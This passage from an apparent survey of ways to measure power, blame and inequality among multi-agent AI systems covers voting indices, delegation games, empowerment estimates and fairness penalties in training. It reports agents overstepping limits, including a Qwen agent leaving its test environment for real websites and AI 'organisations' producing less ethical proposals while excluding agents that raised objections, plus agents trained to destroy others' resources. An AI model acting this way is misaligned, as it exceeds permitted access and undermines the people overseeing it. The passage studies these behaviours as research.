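An evaluator who measures only holdings can miss a complete takeover. If player 2 gives one vote to player 1, the votes change from 50, 49 and 1 to 51, 48 and 1. The Herfindahl index of the votes rises only from 0.490 to 0.491. But player 1 can now win alone, so the Herfindahl index of the Banzhaf shares rises from 0.44 to 1. The same could happen with computing power or money wherever control depends on a threshold.

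For the two-key gate, if a coalition counts as winning when it can cut off agent 3, both indices give shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Because the shares always add up to 1, they describe how control is divided but not how much there is. For example, three players with one vote each have shares of 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity. But if the other two vote at random, a player decides the result half the time under majority rule and only a quarter of the time under unanimity. Aziz and colleagues note that this probability, a version of the Banzhaf index that isn't scaled to add up to 1, is better for measuring actual influence on a decision.

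### Joint control and copies

Sometimes no agent can affect the outcome alone, even though a coordinated group could decide it. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a blog post that grew out of work on POWER, describes a game in which each player flips a coin and everybody wins if the number of heads is odd. As long as at least one other player flips a fair coin, the chance of winning is 50% whatever a given player does, so every player's one-step power is zero. But if all the players agree on which sides to show, they can win every time. A player who has already seen the other coins can also decide the result alone, so an evaluator needs to know what information the agents have as well as what they can do.

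When some agents are copies of one model, it is unclear how many agents to count. Suppose five agents have one vote each and three votes win. If they vote independently, each has a Banzhaf share of 1/5. If two of them are copies that always vote the same way, they act as one player with two votes and a share of 1/2, and the other three agents have 1/6 each. Three such copies would have all the power, because their three votes are enough to win.

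This matters even if the copies don't plan anything. The five GPT-4o-mini agents that emptied the lake in the first month made the same choice without agreeing on it. Anyone who can change the shared model's behaviour, such as its developer or an attacker who finds a prompt that works on it, can change all the copies' votes at once.

Counting copies separately can make an index overstate or understate a player's control. In one of Aziz and colleagues' examples, three players have 2 votes each and a decision needs all 6, so each player has a share of 1/3. If one player splits into two identities with 1 vote each, all four identities are necessary and each has a share of 1/4, which raises the player's total to 1/2. If a decision needs only 5 votes, the same split lowers the player's total to 1/4 on the Banzhaf index and 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index. The player's real control is unchanged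 in both cases, because it can block any decision before and after the split.

Aziz and colleagues prove that a player can at most double its index by splitting into two identities. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) adds that when several large players split their votes, their total Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their share of the votes. These limits are so loose that an evaluator still has to find out which agents act as one.

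*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as one agent if a model with a single rational decision-maker correctly predicts how the group's behaviour responds to interventions. The members don't need to share a goal. In actor-critic learning, for example, one component picks actions to get high scores from another, whose only objective is to predict rewards accurately. The pair behaves like an agent that maximises the actual reward, although neither component does so alone.

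The researchers tried the approach on five simulated countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. When each country used median voting, the model's error was 89% lower than the error from assuming that nothing would change. It was 95% lower with a voting scheme called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, but 9% higher when a random citizen decided for each country.

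This was a proof of concept with simple, made-up preferences. An evaluator could still apply the idea to AI agents by changing their incentives and checking whether a single-agent model predicts what they do together. Copies of one model with different instructions might fail this test, and different models that have learned to work together might pass it.

### Responsibility and blame

Power concerns what agents could do, but after something goes wrong an evaluator may want to know who brought it about. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for this. If at least $k$ other things would have had to change before an agent's action became critical, its responsibility is

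$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is critical, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given supporter's vote became critical, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the figure for a 1001–0 vote as 1/501. Responsibility depends on how people actually voted, whereas the voting indices depend only on the rules. The amounts of responsibility also don't have to add up to 1.

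An agent's degree of blame is its expected responsibility, given what it knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Joint control also makes blame hard to assign. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so he does too. An earlier definition bases each fisherman's blame on how much difference he thought he could make. Each correctly thought he could make almost none, so under that definition no individual is to blame, although the group clearly is.

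Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group and ask how hard it would have been to coordinate. For a given plan, the group's blame is

$$\delta \times \frac{B-c}{B}$$

where $\delta$ is how much less likely the plan would have made the bad outcome and $c$ is the extra cost of carrying it out. $B$ is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how far cost counts as an excuse. The group's overall blame is the highest value for any plan available to it. If the fishermen had no common language, $c$ would be close to $B$ and the group would bear little blame. The researchers then divide the blame among the members using the Shapley value, the general form of the Shapley–Shubik index. If the blame of the whole group were 0.6 and all 100 fishermen were alike, each would have 0.006.

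A member's blame can rise even when the group's blame falls. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill, and the members could have pressured one another to vote for it. If a member who voted no believed that pressure worked less well, the group's blame falls from 0.390 to 0.317, but that member's own blame rises from 0.073 to 0.079, because pressure would have achieved less and so the member's own vote mattered more. Some philosophers reject any such division of blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compares a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and cannot be credited to the ingredients in fixed amounts.

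The discount for the difficulty of coordination is also useful for measuring power, as an alternative to counting either every conceivable coalition or only those that already exist. Suppose agents 1 and 2 at the two-key gate could cut off 4 units, but coordinating is moderately difficult, so the evaluator applies a discount of a quarter. Their joint power over agent 3 is then 3, and the Shapley value assigns 1.5 to each. If they gain a private communication channel, the evaluator should apply a smaller discount. However, there is no standard way to choose the discount.

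### Delegation games

Agents often act for people, whose interests may suffer even when the agents do well by their own standards. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models groups in which each person, or principal, delegates to one agent. It separates failures caused by an agent serving its principal badly from failures caused by the agents working together badly.

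In one example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront road 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers that value by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road.

| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

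Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it and get an average of 3. They would average 4 if they took different roads, so they have failed to cooperate, even if each car's goals exactly match its passenger's. If a passenger would rather see the sea, that passenger's car has also failed to serve them by taking the autobahn.

Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment and capability, which gives four measures, each between 0 and 1:

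- Individual alignment, $IA^i$, is how closely agent $i$'s preferences match its principal's.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best possible reply to the others.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability, $CC$, is how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieve. It is 0 if both cars always take the autobahn, 0.5 if they split up half the time and 1 if they always do.

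The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff, $\hat w(\sigma)$, can fall below the best achievable, $\hat w_\star$:

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w(\sigma) \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i(1-IA^i) + r^*\Big[(w_0-w_\epsilon) + (1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)\Big] + R(\sigma)$$

The first term on the right is the possible loss from agents that want the wrong things. It weights principals by the strength of their preferences, $\hat m^i$. The constant $K$ depends on how the evaluator measures distance between preferences. The square bracket covers the agents' own performance: $w_\star$ is their best possible average payoff, $w_0$ is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst average their individual mistakes could lead to. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.

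If the cars want exactly what their passengers want and make no individual mistakes, only the cooperation term remains. When both cars take the autobahn, this term is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which equals the passengers' average loss.

The last term, $R(\sigma)$, covers the problem that perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative agents may still favour whichever principal's agent uses the larger units. Suppose passenger 2 values the autobahn at 5 instead of 6, so the best plan sends car 1 there and gives the passengers 6 + 2 = 8 in total. If the designer of car 2 multiplies all of its payoffs by ten, the car still ranks every outcome as its passenger does. But cars that cooperate perfectly to maximise their own total will now send car 2 to the autobahn, because 2 + 50 is more than 6 + 20. The passengers then get 2 + 5 = 7 instead of 8.

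Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games, mostly with about ten outcomes in the main experiment, and found that the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. The model covers only single-round games in which the principals cannot act. It also reveals little about fairness, since the average payoff is 4 whether the cars take turns on the autobahn or the same passenger gets it every day. It does not count people outside the game either. For example, firms' pricing agents with high collective capability might serve all their principals very well by overcharging customers.

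### The order of communication

So far, the rules have determined who can affect the outcome, but when language models discuss a decision, who speaks first can matter too. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that the pattern of communication between models matters more than how capable or well aligned they are.

Researchers had four agents review 5,760 artificial loan applications in turn. All four used the same model, but their prompts gave them different roles: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last made the decision. The researchers varied only the order of the agents.

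| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 |

Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did, so the first agent had a good deal of influence without any formal authority, and so did whoever set the order. A voting index would not measure this influence. It would assign all the power to the last agent because that agent alone makes the decision.

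When the agents instead worked separately and a judge combined their views, the order no longer mattered, but the smallest model approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Llama 3.1 70B was more selective, approving 81.7% overall, with rates ranging from 75% for applicants with low scores to 90% for those with high scores.

These results show that order can matter a great deal, but they don't support the claim that scale and alignment matter less. The gap between the best and worst orders fell from 59 points for the smallest model to about 22 for the two large ones. Bajaj and colleagues reply that scale makes agents more likely to follow one another, since the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error. However, copies of a capable model may also agree because they read the same evidence in the same way.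 The experiment also never compared better-aligned with worse-aligned models, so it cannot show that alignment is unimportant. The paper reports the size of the effect inconsistently, giving a range of 14 points for large models in the main text and nearly 22 in the appendix.

Results from newer models are stronger evidence against the general claim. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested how often groups of agents carried out harmful tasks. With Qwen3-VL, the rate was 37% when a central agent directed the others and 20–21% when the agents formed a chain or could all communicate. With Llama 70B, the arrangement in which all could communicate was the riskiest. With GPT-5.4, the rate was at most 3% in every arrangement. The best arrangement thus depends on the model, and a well-aligned model may make the choice much less important.

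*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tests whether a particular message changed the outcome by holding all the earlier computation fixed and changing only whether that message reaches the agent that acts. Comparing whole arrangements doesn't separate one message's effect from the others'. Blocking or delaying a recommendation reduced violations in optional tasks, but withholding a message could also prevent an agent from completing a task safely. The tasks were artificial and involved a single action, so the results don't show how often either effect occurs in practice.

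An evaluator can use the same method to measure an agent's actual influence, by changing the agent's message and recording how the group's decision changes. The evaluator also has to test different speaking orders, because an agent with little influence in one position may have a lot in another. Four agents can speak in 24 orders, but ten can speak in more than 3.6 million, so the evaluator can test only a sample of the orders in larger groups.

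## Defining and estimating a measure in any environment

In the gate example, the agents and their goals were obvious. Suppose instead that a company uses a team of language models to handle complaints by searching records, writing emails and issuing refunds. Before measuring power in this system, an evaluator has to decide which parts of it are agents, which outcomes count as different, how far ahead to look and what would be a good result for each agent. Some measures also require a reference policy.

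### Who counts as an agent

An evaluator can count each model, each team or each owner as an agent, and this choice can change the results a lot. If five software agents earn 3 units each, the Gini coefficient is 0. But if four of them work for one person and the fifth for another, the two people earn 12 and 3, and the Gini coefficient is 0.3. An evaluator can use the first figure to check whether a platform treats all agents alike, or the second if they care about the people the agents work for. They may also have to decide whether to count copies of one model as a single agent, because the copies may act as one.

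*Learning to Choose* (2026) treats a chain of language-model agents as one unit, whose action is its choice of a scientific method and whose outcome is the result of the computation. The paper's measure, "system empowerment", is low when the choice of method has little effect on the result, for example because one agent misunderstands another. The measure can show that a team has lost control of its work, but not which member controls the others.

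The list of agents can also differ between measures. A measure of inequality in medical appointments should include every patient, even those who take no part in the booking, while a measure of power over the bookings needs to include only the agents who can affect them.

### How finely to describe states

Suppose an agent can leave a lamp off or switch it on at 50% or 51% brightness. If the evaluator records both brightness levels as "on", there are two outcomes, and the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the evaluator then starts recording them as separate states, there are three outcomes, and empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, although the agent's abilities have not changed.

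Extra detail has this effect only if the agent controls it. If the brightness varies at random between 50% and 51%, an observer who sees it learns nothing more about what the agent chose, and empowerment stays at 1 bit.

*Empowerment* (2013) gives the example of an agent that can push a box around a grid. Empowerment is the same in every cell if the state includes only the agent's position, but it is higher near the box if the state also includes the box's position. If the agent can't move the box, including the box's position makes no difference.

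Describing the state in too much detail can make the measure useless. If the state includes a record of the agent's past actions, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With five actions and five steps, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, so empowerment is 11.6 bits everywhere, even at a dead end. Evaluators of language models could easily make this mistake, because the obvious description of the state is the transcript, which contains everything the model has written.

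To avoid this, an evaluator can choose which parts of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls this choice a sensor. For the complaints team, the sensor might include refunds and emails to customers but not the wording of internal notes.

### How far ahead to look

*Empowerment* also describes an agent in a maze of 100 cells that can move in four directions or stay put. If the evaluator looks only one step ahead, an agent in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. Over five steps, empowerment in the maze ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 reachable cells. Over 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so empowerment is the same 6.6 bits in every position.

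Inequality depends on the horizon too. If two agents take turns receiving 12 units, one agent per day, the Gini coefficient of their totals is 0.5 after one day and 0 after two. No horizon suits every purpose, but an evaluator should use one at least as long as the harm in question takes to appear.

### What stands in for reward

A language model answering complaints doesn't collect any reward. An evaluator can still compare agents by their money, by the tasks they complete, or by how well they could achieve many different goals on average, as POWER does.

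Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use a list of goals, each defined by the set of histories that would satisfy it. The list can include goals that depend on the order of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee. Using a list also solves the problem with the lamp, because the extra state adds nothing if no goal on the list depends on whether the brightness is 50% or 51%. However, someone has to write the list, and any goal they leave out gets no weight.

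Another approach uses only the agents' policies. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how one agent's action changes its teammates' certainty about what to do. In the paper's example, two players must both reach a target, and player 1 can step on a key that opens a lock in player 2's way. Player 2 then becomes much more likely to take that path, so player 1 gets credit. If the key opened other locks, player 2 would have more options but no better chance of reaching the target.

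When agents act at the same time, the method updates their positions one by one and averages over the possible orders. An evaluator can do this afterwards from stored records, but needs the probability that each agent assigned to each action. The number of calculations also grows exponentially with the number of agents. A more basic problem is that certainty isn't always good for an agent, since one that a rival has cornered may also be very certain of what to do.

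### When exact calculation is impossible

In a small environment, an evaluator can calculate empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all sequences of actions equally likely and repeatedly gives more weight to those whose outcomes are easiest to distinguish from the rest. But five actions over 20 steps make about 95 trillion sequences, so *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) samples only some of them. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn skills, then estimates its empowerment from the number of skills it can carry out from a given state. This estimate leaves out abilities that the agent never learned as skills.

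A more general method is to run the system many times from the same starting point and average the results. These runs, called rollouts, require a simulator and the agents' policies. The main error comes from chance, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

Chance can also make agents look more powerful than they are. One-step adversarial power depends on the action that is worst for the victim, so the evaluator estimates the victim's return after each action and takes the lowest estimate. Suppose agent 1 has ten actions, none of which affects agent 2, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 units. The lowest of the ten will be about 3 units too low on average, so agent 1 will seem to have a power of about 3 when it has none. To avoid this, the evaluator can find the worst action in one set of runs and measure its effect in a new set.

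Comparisons are more precise if the evaluator can reset the simulator to the same state and reuse the same random numbers. Any difference between two runs then comes from the action. In the gate example, a single reset would show what happens when agent 1 tries to close the gate. But the evaluator has to reset everything that matters, including the agents' memories. Nobody can reset real customers or live websites, and simulated ones may behave differently.

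Repeated runs are slow, so an evaluator may prefer a learned value function, which is usually a neural network trained to predict an agent's return from any state. It needs a lot of training data but can then evaluate thousands of states with little computation. Its predictions are least reliable for states that are rare in the data, which are often the ones that matter most for power. If agent 1 has never closed the gate, the training data contains no examples of what would follow. The predictions also become outdated when the agents change their behaviour.

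An evaluator who has only logs can't make agents try anything new, and so can't detect an unused power like agent 1's. But logs can help the evaluator check whether people still get what they want.

Suppose each user of a system has one of four goals, all equally common. Users achieve their goal in a share $p$ = 0.9 of interactions. Each interaction satisfies one of the four goals on average, so by chance it would satisfy the user's goal in a share $q$ = 0.25 of cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the outcomes must then reveal at least this much about what users wanted:

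$$p\,\big(\log_2 p - \log_2 q\big) + (1-p)\,\big(\log_2(1-p) - \log_2(1-q)\big)$$

Here the result is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. It would be 0 if users succeeded no more often than chance, so a fall over time could mean that they are losing control. But the result would still be 0.42 bits if the system always satisfied one of the other three goals instead of the one the user wanted, so the evaluator must also check that $p$ is higher than $q$. The method requires labels for what each user wanted and which goals each outcome satisfied, and mistakes in these labels carry over to the result.

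*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses records of real chatbot conversations to estimate how often they disempower users. It found signs that the conversation had distorted the user's beliefs in 0.048% of cases and their actions in 0.018%. The confidence interval for the first figure is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it covers only sampling error. The true rates are probably higher, as stated in the paper. Logs also usually don't show what users did after the conversation ended.

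### The empowerment of language-model agents

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) notes that estimates of empowerment in complex environments are expensive and may rely on loose bounds, which makes them hard to interpret. Text adds the problem that people can describe the same state in countless ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method for text called EELMA, which needs only records of what agents saw and did. It estimates effective empowerment, the information that an agent's action carries about a later state:

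$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t\,;\,s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in state $s_t$, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. Like Yang and colleagues' measure for bystanders, the formula uses the agent's actual behavior rather than the behavior that would convey the most information. *Active Inference* (2026) makes a related distinction between the control an environment allows, the control an agent believes it has and what the agent can actually do.

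An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero, regardless of what else it could do. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made their actions vary. But agent 1 in system B opens the gate every morning, so it would score zero, and the measure would not capture the unused power that the gate example illustrates.

EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should have similar numbers. It then trains neural networks to distinguish the true later state from states in other episodes, both with and without the agent's action as an input. The estimate is higher when including the action helps the networks more.

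Song and colleagues checked the method on two games simple enough for them to estimate empowerment by counting how often each action led to each state. One was a small grid with boxes and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlation between the method's estimates and the count-based estimates was 0.80 to 0.94. The researchers then had a language model reword the descriptions of the states.

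| Average empowerment (bits) | Fixed wording | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, counting | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| Grid, EELMA | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi, counting | 0.295 | 0.082 |
| Tower of Hanoi, EELMA | 0.223 | 0.025 |

Counting failed when the wording varied, probably because so many descriptions occurred only once, with one action, which left no other action to compare. EELMA worked well on the grid, but its average for the Tower of Hanoi fell by almost 90%. Song and colleagues report a typical error of only 0.13 bits for individual Tower of Hanoi states with varied wording, which is hard to reconcile with an average that is 0.27 bits too low.

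They also tested agents on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 or Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment generally performed better. But across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and performance was only 0.39.

Qwen did poorly at the tasks on the imitation of Reddit, but its empowerment was high. In 43 of 106 attempts, it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the estimate, but an evaluator looking for unexpected power would want to know about it. The results of a customer-service test were less useful because the agents controlled differences that nobody cared about, as with the lamp's brightness. When all the models failed nearly every task, the smaller ones had higher empowerment because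 they made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

In another experiment, agents had to find a password on a hidden page and log in to an online shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Its average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the absolute values aren't reliable. But the difference shows that EELMA can detect an important step without anyone specifying in advance that logging in matters.

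These evaluator-side measures each describe one agent's effect on its environment, not the group as a whole. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. To study a group, an evaluator could estimate how much knowing each agent's actions helps predict what later happens to each of the others.

### Organisations of AI agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of language models with single models on 12 business tasks. They counted each model with its own role as an agent.

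In ten of the tasks, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns at an AI consultancy exchanged emails and wrote a joint proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The researchers took these scenarios from cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coders built software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

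A language model graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using a rubric adapted from the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, the ethics scores came from the share of misinformation among the recommended articles and the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows how much higher or lower the organisations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

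| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in every setting. Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap on those tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organisations also gave the organisations' proposals lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

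The gap nearly disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings but stayed the same for news recommendations. The researchers found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. They claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings, not that every model has them. Changing how the consultancy was arranged made little difference across 90 variations, whereas the order of speakers did make a difference in Bajaj and colleagues' loan experiment.

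All of these scores describe what the group produced together, but only some are evaluator-side measures. Business value was a goal assigned to the agents, as were lower costs and fewer missed cases in the sepsis task. The share of misinformation comes closest to an evaluator-side measure, because the agents' task was to maximise views. None of the scores measures inequality, relative power or the division of control within the group.

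The transcripts contain more evidence about control. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, and others responded by leaving those agents out of later emails. An evaluator could record how often an objection changes the final proposal and how often the group excludes the agent that raised it. This would distinguish a group in which nobody objected from one that excluded agents for objecting, even if both wrote the same proposal.

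### Measures for whole societies

Researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in 2025 to track how AI changes the balance of power in society. It starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, it would describe one group's power over the other by six components:

- its bases, which are resources such as data and money
- its means of using them, such as passing laws
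- the scope, or which of the other group's actions it can affect
- the degree to which it changes the likelihood of those actions
- the cost to the group that exerts the influence
- the cost to the group that is subject to it.

Four groups make 12 ordered pairs, so the full index would have at least 72 entries. Nobody had computed it when the proposal appeared. Its designers had completed only concept development, the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on such indices.

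The index's designers have not chosen weights for its components and note that the components may not be comparable. The weights could easily determine the ranking. Suppose a technology company scores 0.9 for bases and 0.3 for means, while a government scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the company leads 0.60 to 0.55. If means count double, the government leads 0.60 to 0.50. The designers want a panel of experts to settle the index's contents through several rounds of anonymous surveys, with a summary of everyone's answers after each round. They also plan to publish a detailed profile of each group, which would make the effect of the weights easier to see.

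The panel would also decide how to handle missing data. Companies and governments may keep some of the most important figures secret, such as how much computing power they have. If the index filled these gaps with averages, a powerful but secretive company would look ordinary. Reporting the range of plausible values would be better. The index focuses on power that groups exercise, so it could underestimate a group that rarely uses its power, although the figures for bases would capture some of this.

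*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides differences in people's access to AI agents into availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality and quantity. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. It is hard to reduce to one number because, for example, an aggressive agent may be good at negotiating but bad at customer service. The paper doesn't propose weights or compute any figures, and it lists developing metrics as future research.

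They point out that differences in the quality and number of people's agents can compound. If one person has 100 agents that each complete 90% of their tasks and another has a single agent that completes 30%, the first person gets 300 times as much done, provided there are enough separate tasks. Separate indices of quality and quantity would not show this. Even with identical agents, some people will achieve more than others, so an evaluator should also measure what people achieve.

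People without an agent pose a problem for any index of quality. Suppose two people have agents of quality 8 and two have none. If the index leaves out the people without agents, the Gini coefficient is 0, and it rises to 0.17 when those two people get agents of quality 4. If the index counts having no agent as a quality of zero, the same change lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.17. The second method makes more sense when people can't get an agent, but it would exaggerate the disadvantage of those who don't want one.

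## Adding a measure to training

Once an evaluator can compute a measure, a designer may want the agents to improve it. For example, if one agent takes most of the harvest, the designer could reward the agents for sharing it more equally. The measure is then no longer evaluator-side, because the agents now pursue it. Designers have put such measures into every agent's reward, a single assistant's reward, the objective of a planner that sets rules for the others, and the instructions of one team member. The choice matters because agents can often improve a measure in ways that nobody wanted.

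### Penalties for inequality

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more, though usually not as much. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used this model to train agents. Agent $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,\,0)$$

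where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having less than others and $\beta$ sets the penalty for having more. In a Markov game, different agents seldom receive rewards at the same step, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

They trained groups of five agents on the river game and on a version of the apple game. Agents without either penalty did badly in both. In the river game, the penalty for having more worked well, and groups learned to have two members clean while the rest harvested. The penalty for having less didn't help. In the apple game, the penalty for having less worked much better. One agent with this penalty was enough to keep the apples growing, because it used a beam to fine agents that harvested too much.

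The groups lost a great deal of reward to these fines, which counting only apples would miss. When the researchers delayed the fines, the benefits disappeared, which suggests that the fines worked as an early warning. Without that warning, an agent that overharvests would have to learn from a shortage that arrives much later.

A penalty for having less can also give agents a reason to destroy what others have. Suppose three agents have returns of (4, 4, 10) and $\alpha$ is 5, the value that worked best in the experiments. Agent 1's utility is 4 − (5/2) × 6 = −11. If somebody destroys 6 of agent 3's units, the returns become (4, 4, 4) and agent 1's utility rises to 4, although its return is still 4. Equality, as Perolat and colleagues define it, rises from 0.78 to its maximum of 1. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reducing inequality by harming the better off without helping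 anyone.

Hughes and colleagues observed levelling down in a small test. Two agents gathered apples in separate rooms, and one room started with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour hadn't yet collected. Ordinary learners had no reason to press it and didn't, but agents that disliked having less pressed it. In another test, the button gave away an agent's own remaining apples, and agents that disliked having more pressed it.

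Wei and colleagues designed a reward that avoids the incentive to level down. Each agent's utility is a kind of average of everybody's returns:

$$u_i = \left(\sum_{j} w_j\,(R^j)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and set how much each agent's return, including agent $i$'s own, counts in agent $i$'s utility. At $\rho = 1$, the utility is a weighted average of the returns, and lower values of $\rho$ give more importance to low returns. With equal weights, the utility is the average return multiplied by 1 minus Atkinson's index, with $\varepsilon = 1 - \rho$. As long as all returns are positive, lowering an agent's return can't raise the utility. In the example, if $\rho$ is 0.2 and agent 1 gives its own return a weight of 0.3 and each of the others 0.35, levelling down reduces its utility from 5.6 to 4.

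Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents on a harder river game, where cleaning attempts failed half the time. Both agents trained with their reward did a substantial amount of cleaning in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. They also collected more than twice as much reward per step, 0.31 compared with 0.14. In the single-seed comparison on the apple game, inequity-averse pairs collected less than selfish ones, 0.43 compared with 0.49. Hughes and colleagues studied groups of five, so the results for pairs may not apply to their setting.

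The two parts of Wei and colleagues' reward had different effects in the river game. Agents cleaned more when they cared more about each other's returns, but at the extreme both the rewards and the work became very unequal. Lowering $\rho$ made the rewards and the work more equal but didn't change total cleaning much. A designer who rewards agents only for fairness may therefore get a group that shares equally but still does too little work.

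### Penalties for power

Li and Dennis train agents to limit one-step adversarial power, which is how much another agent could cost them by doing its worst for a single step. Agent $i$'s objective is

$$U_i = U_i^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,U_i^{\text{power}}$$

where $U_i^{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary return and $U_i^{\text{power}}$ is minus the power that others have over agent $i$, added up over the episode. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much return the agent should give up to be less vulnerable.

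Their Attack-Defense game shows how this works. Each player can choose an exposed action or a defended one, and can also attack.

| Player 1's action | Reward if player 2 doesn't attack | Reward if player 2 attacks | Player 2's power over player 1 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3λ |
| Defended | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two objectives are equal when 3 − 3λ = 2, so player 1 should switch to the defended action once λ exceeds 1/3. The exposed action would also earn 3 − 3λ on average if player 2 attacked with probability λ, so a designer can think of λ as the chance that another agent will fail or turn hostile. Li and Dennis extend this reasoning to longer games and use it to prove that there is always an equilibrium in which every agent balances reward and power in this way.

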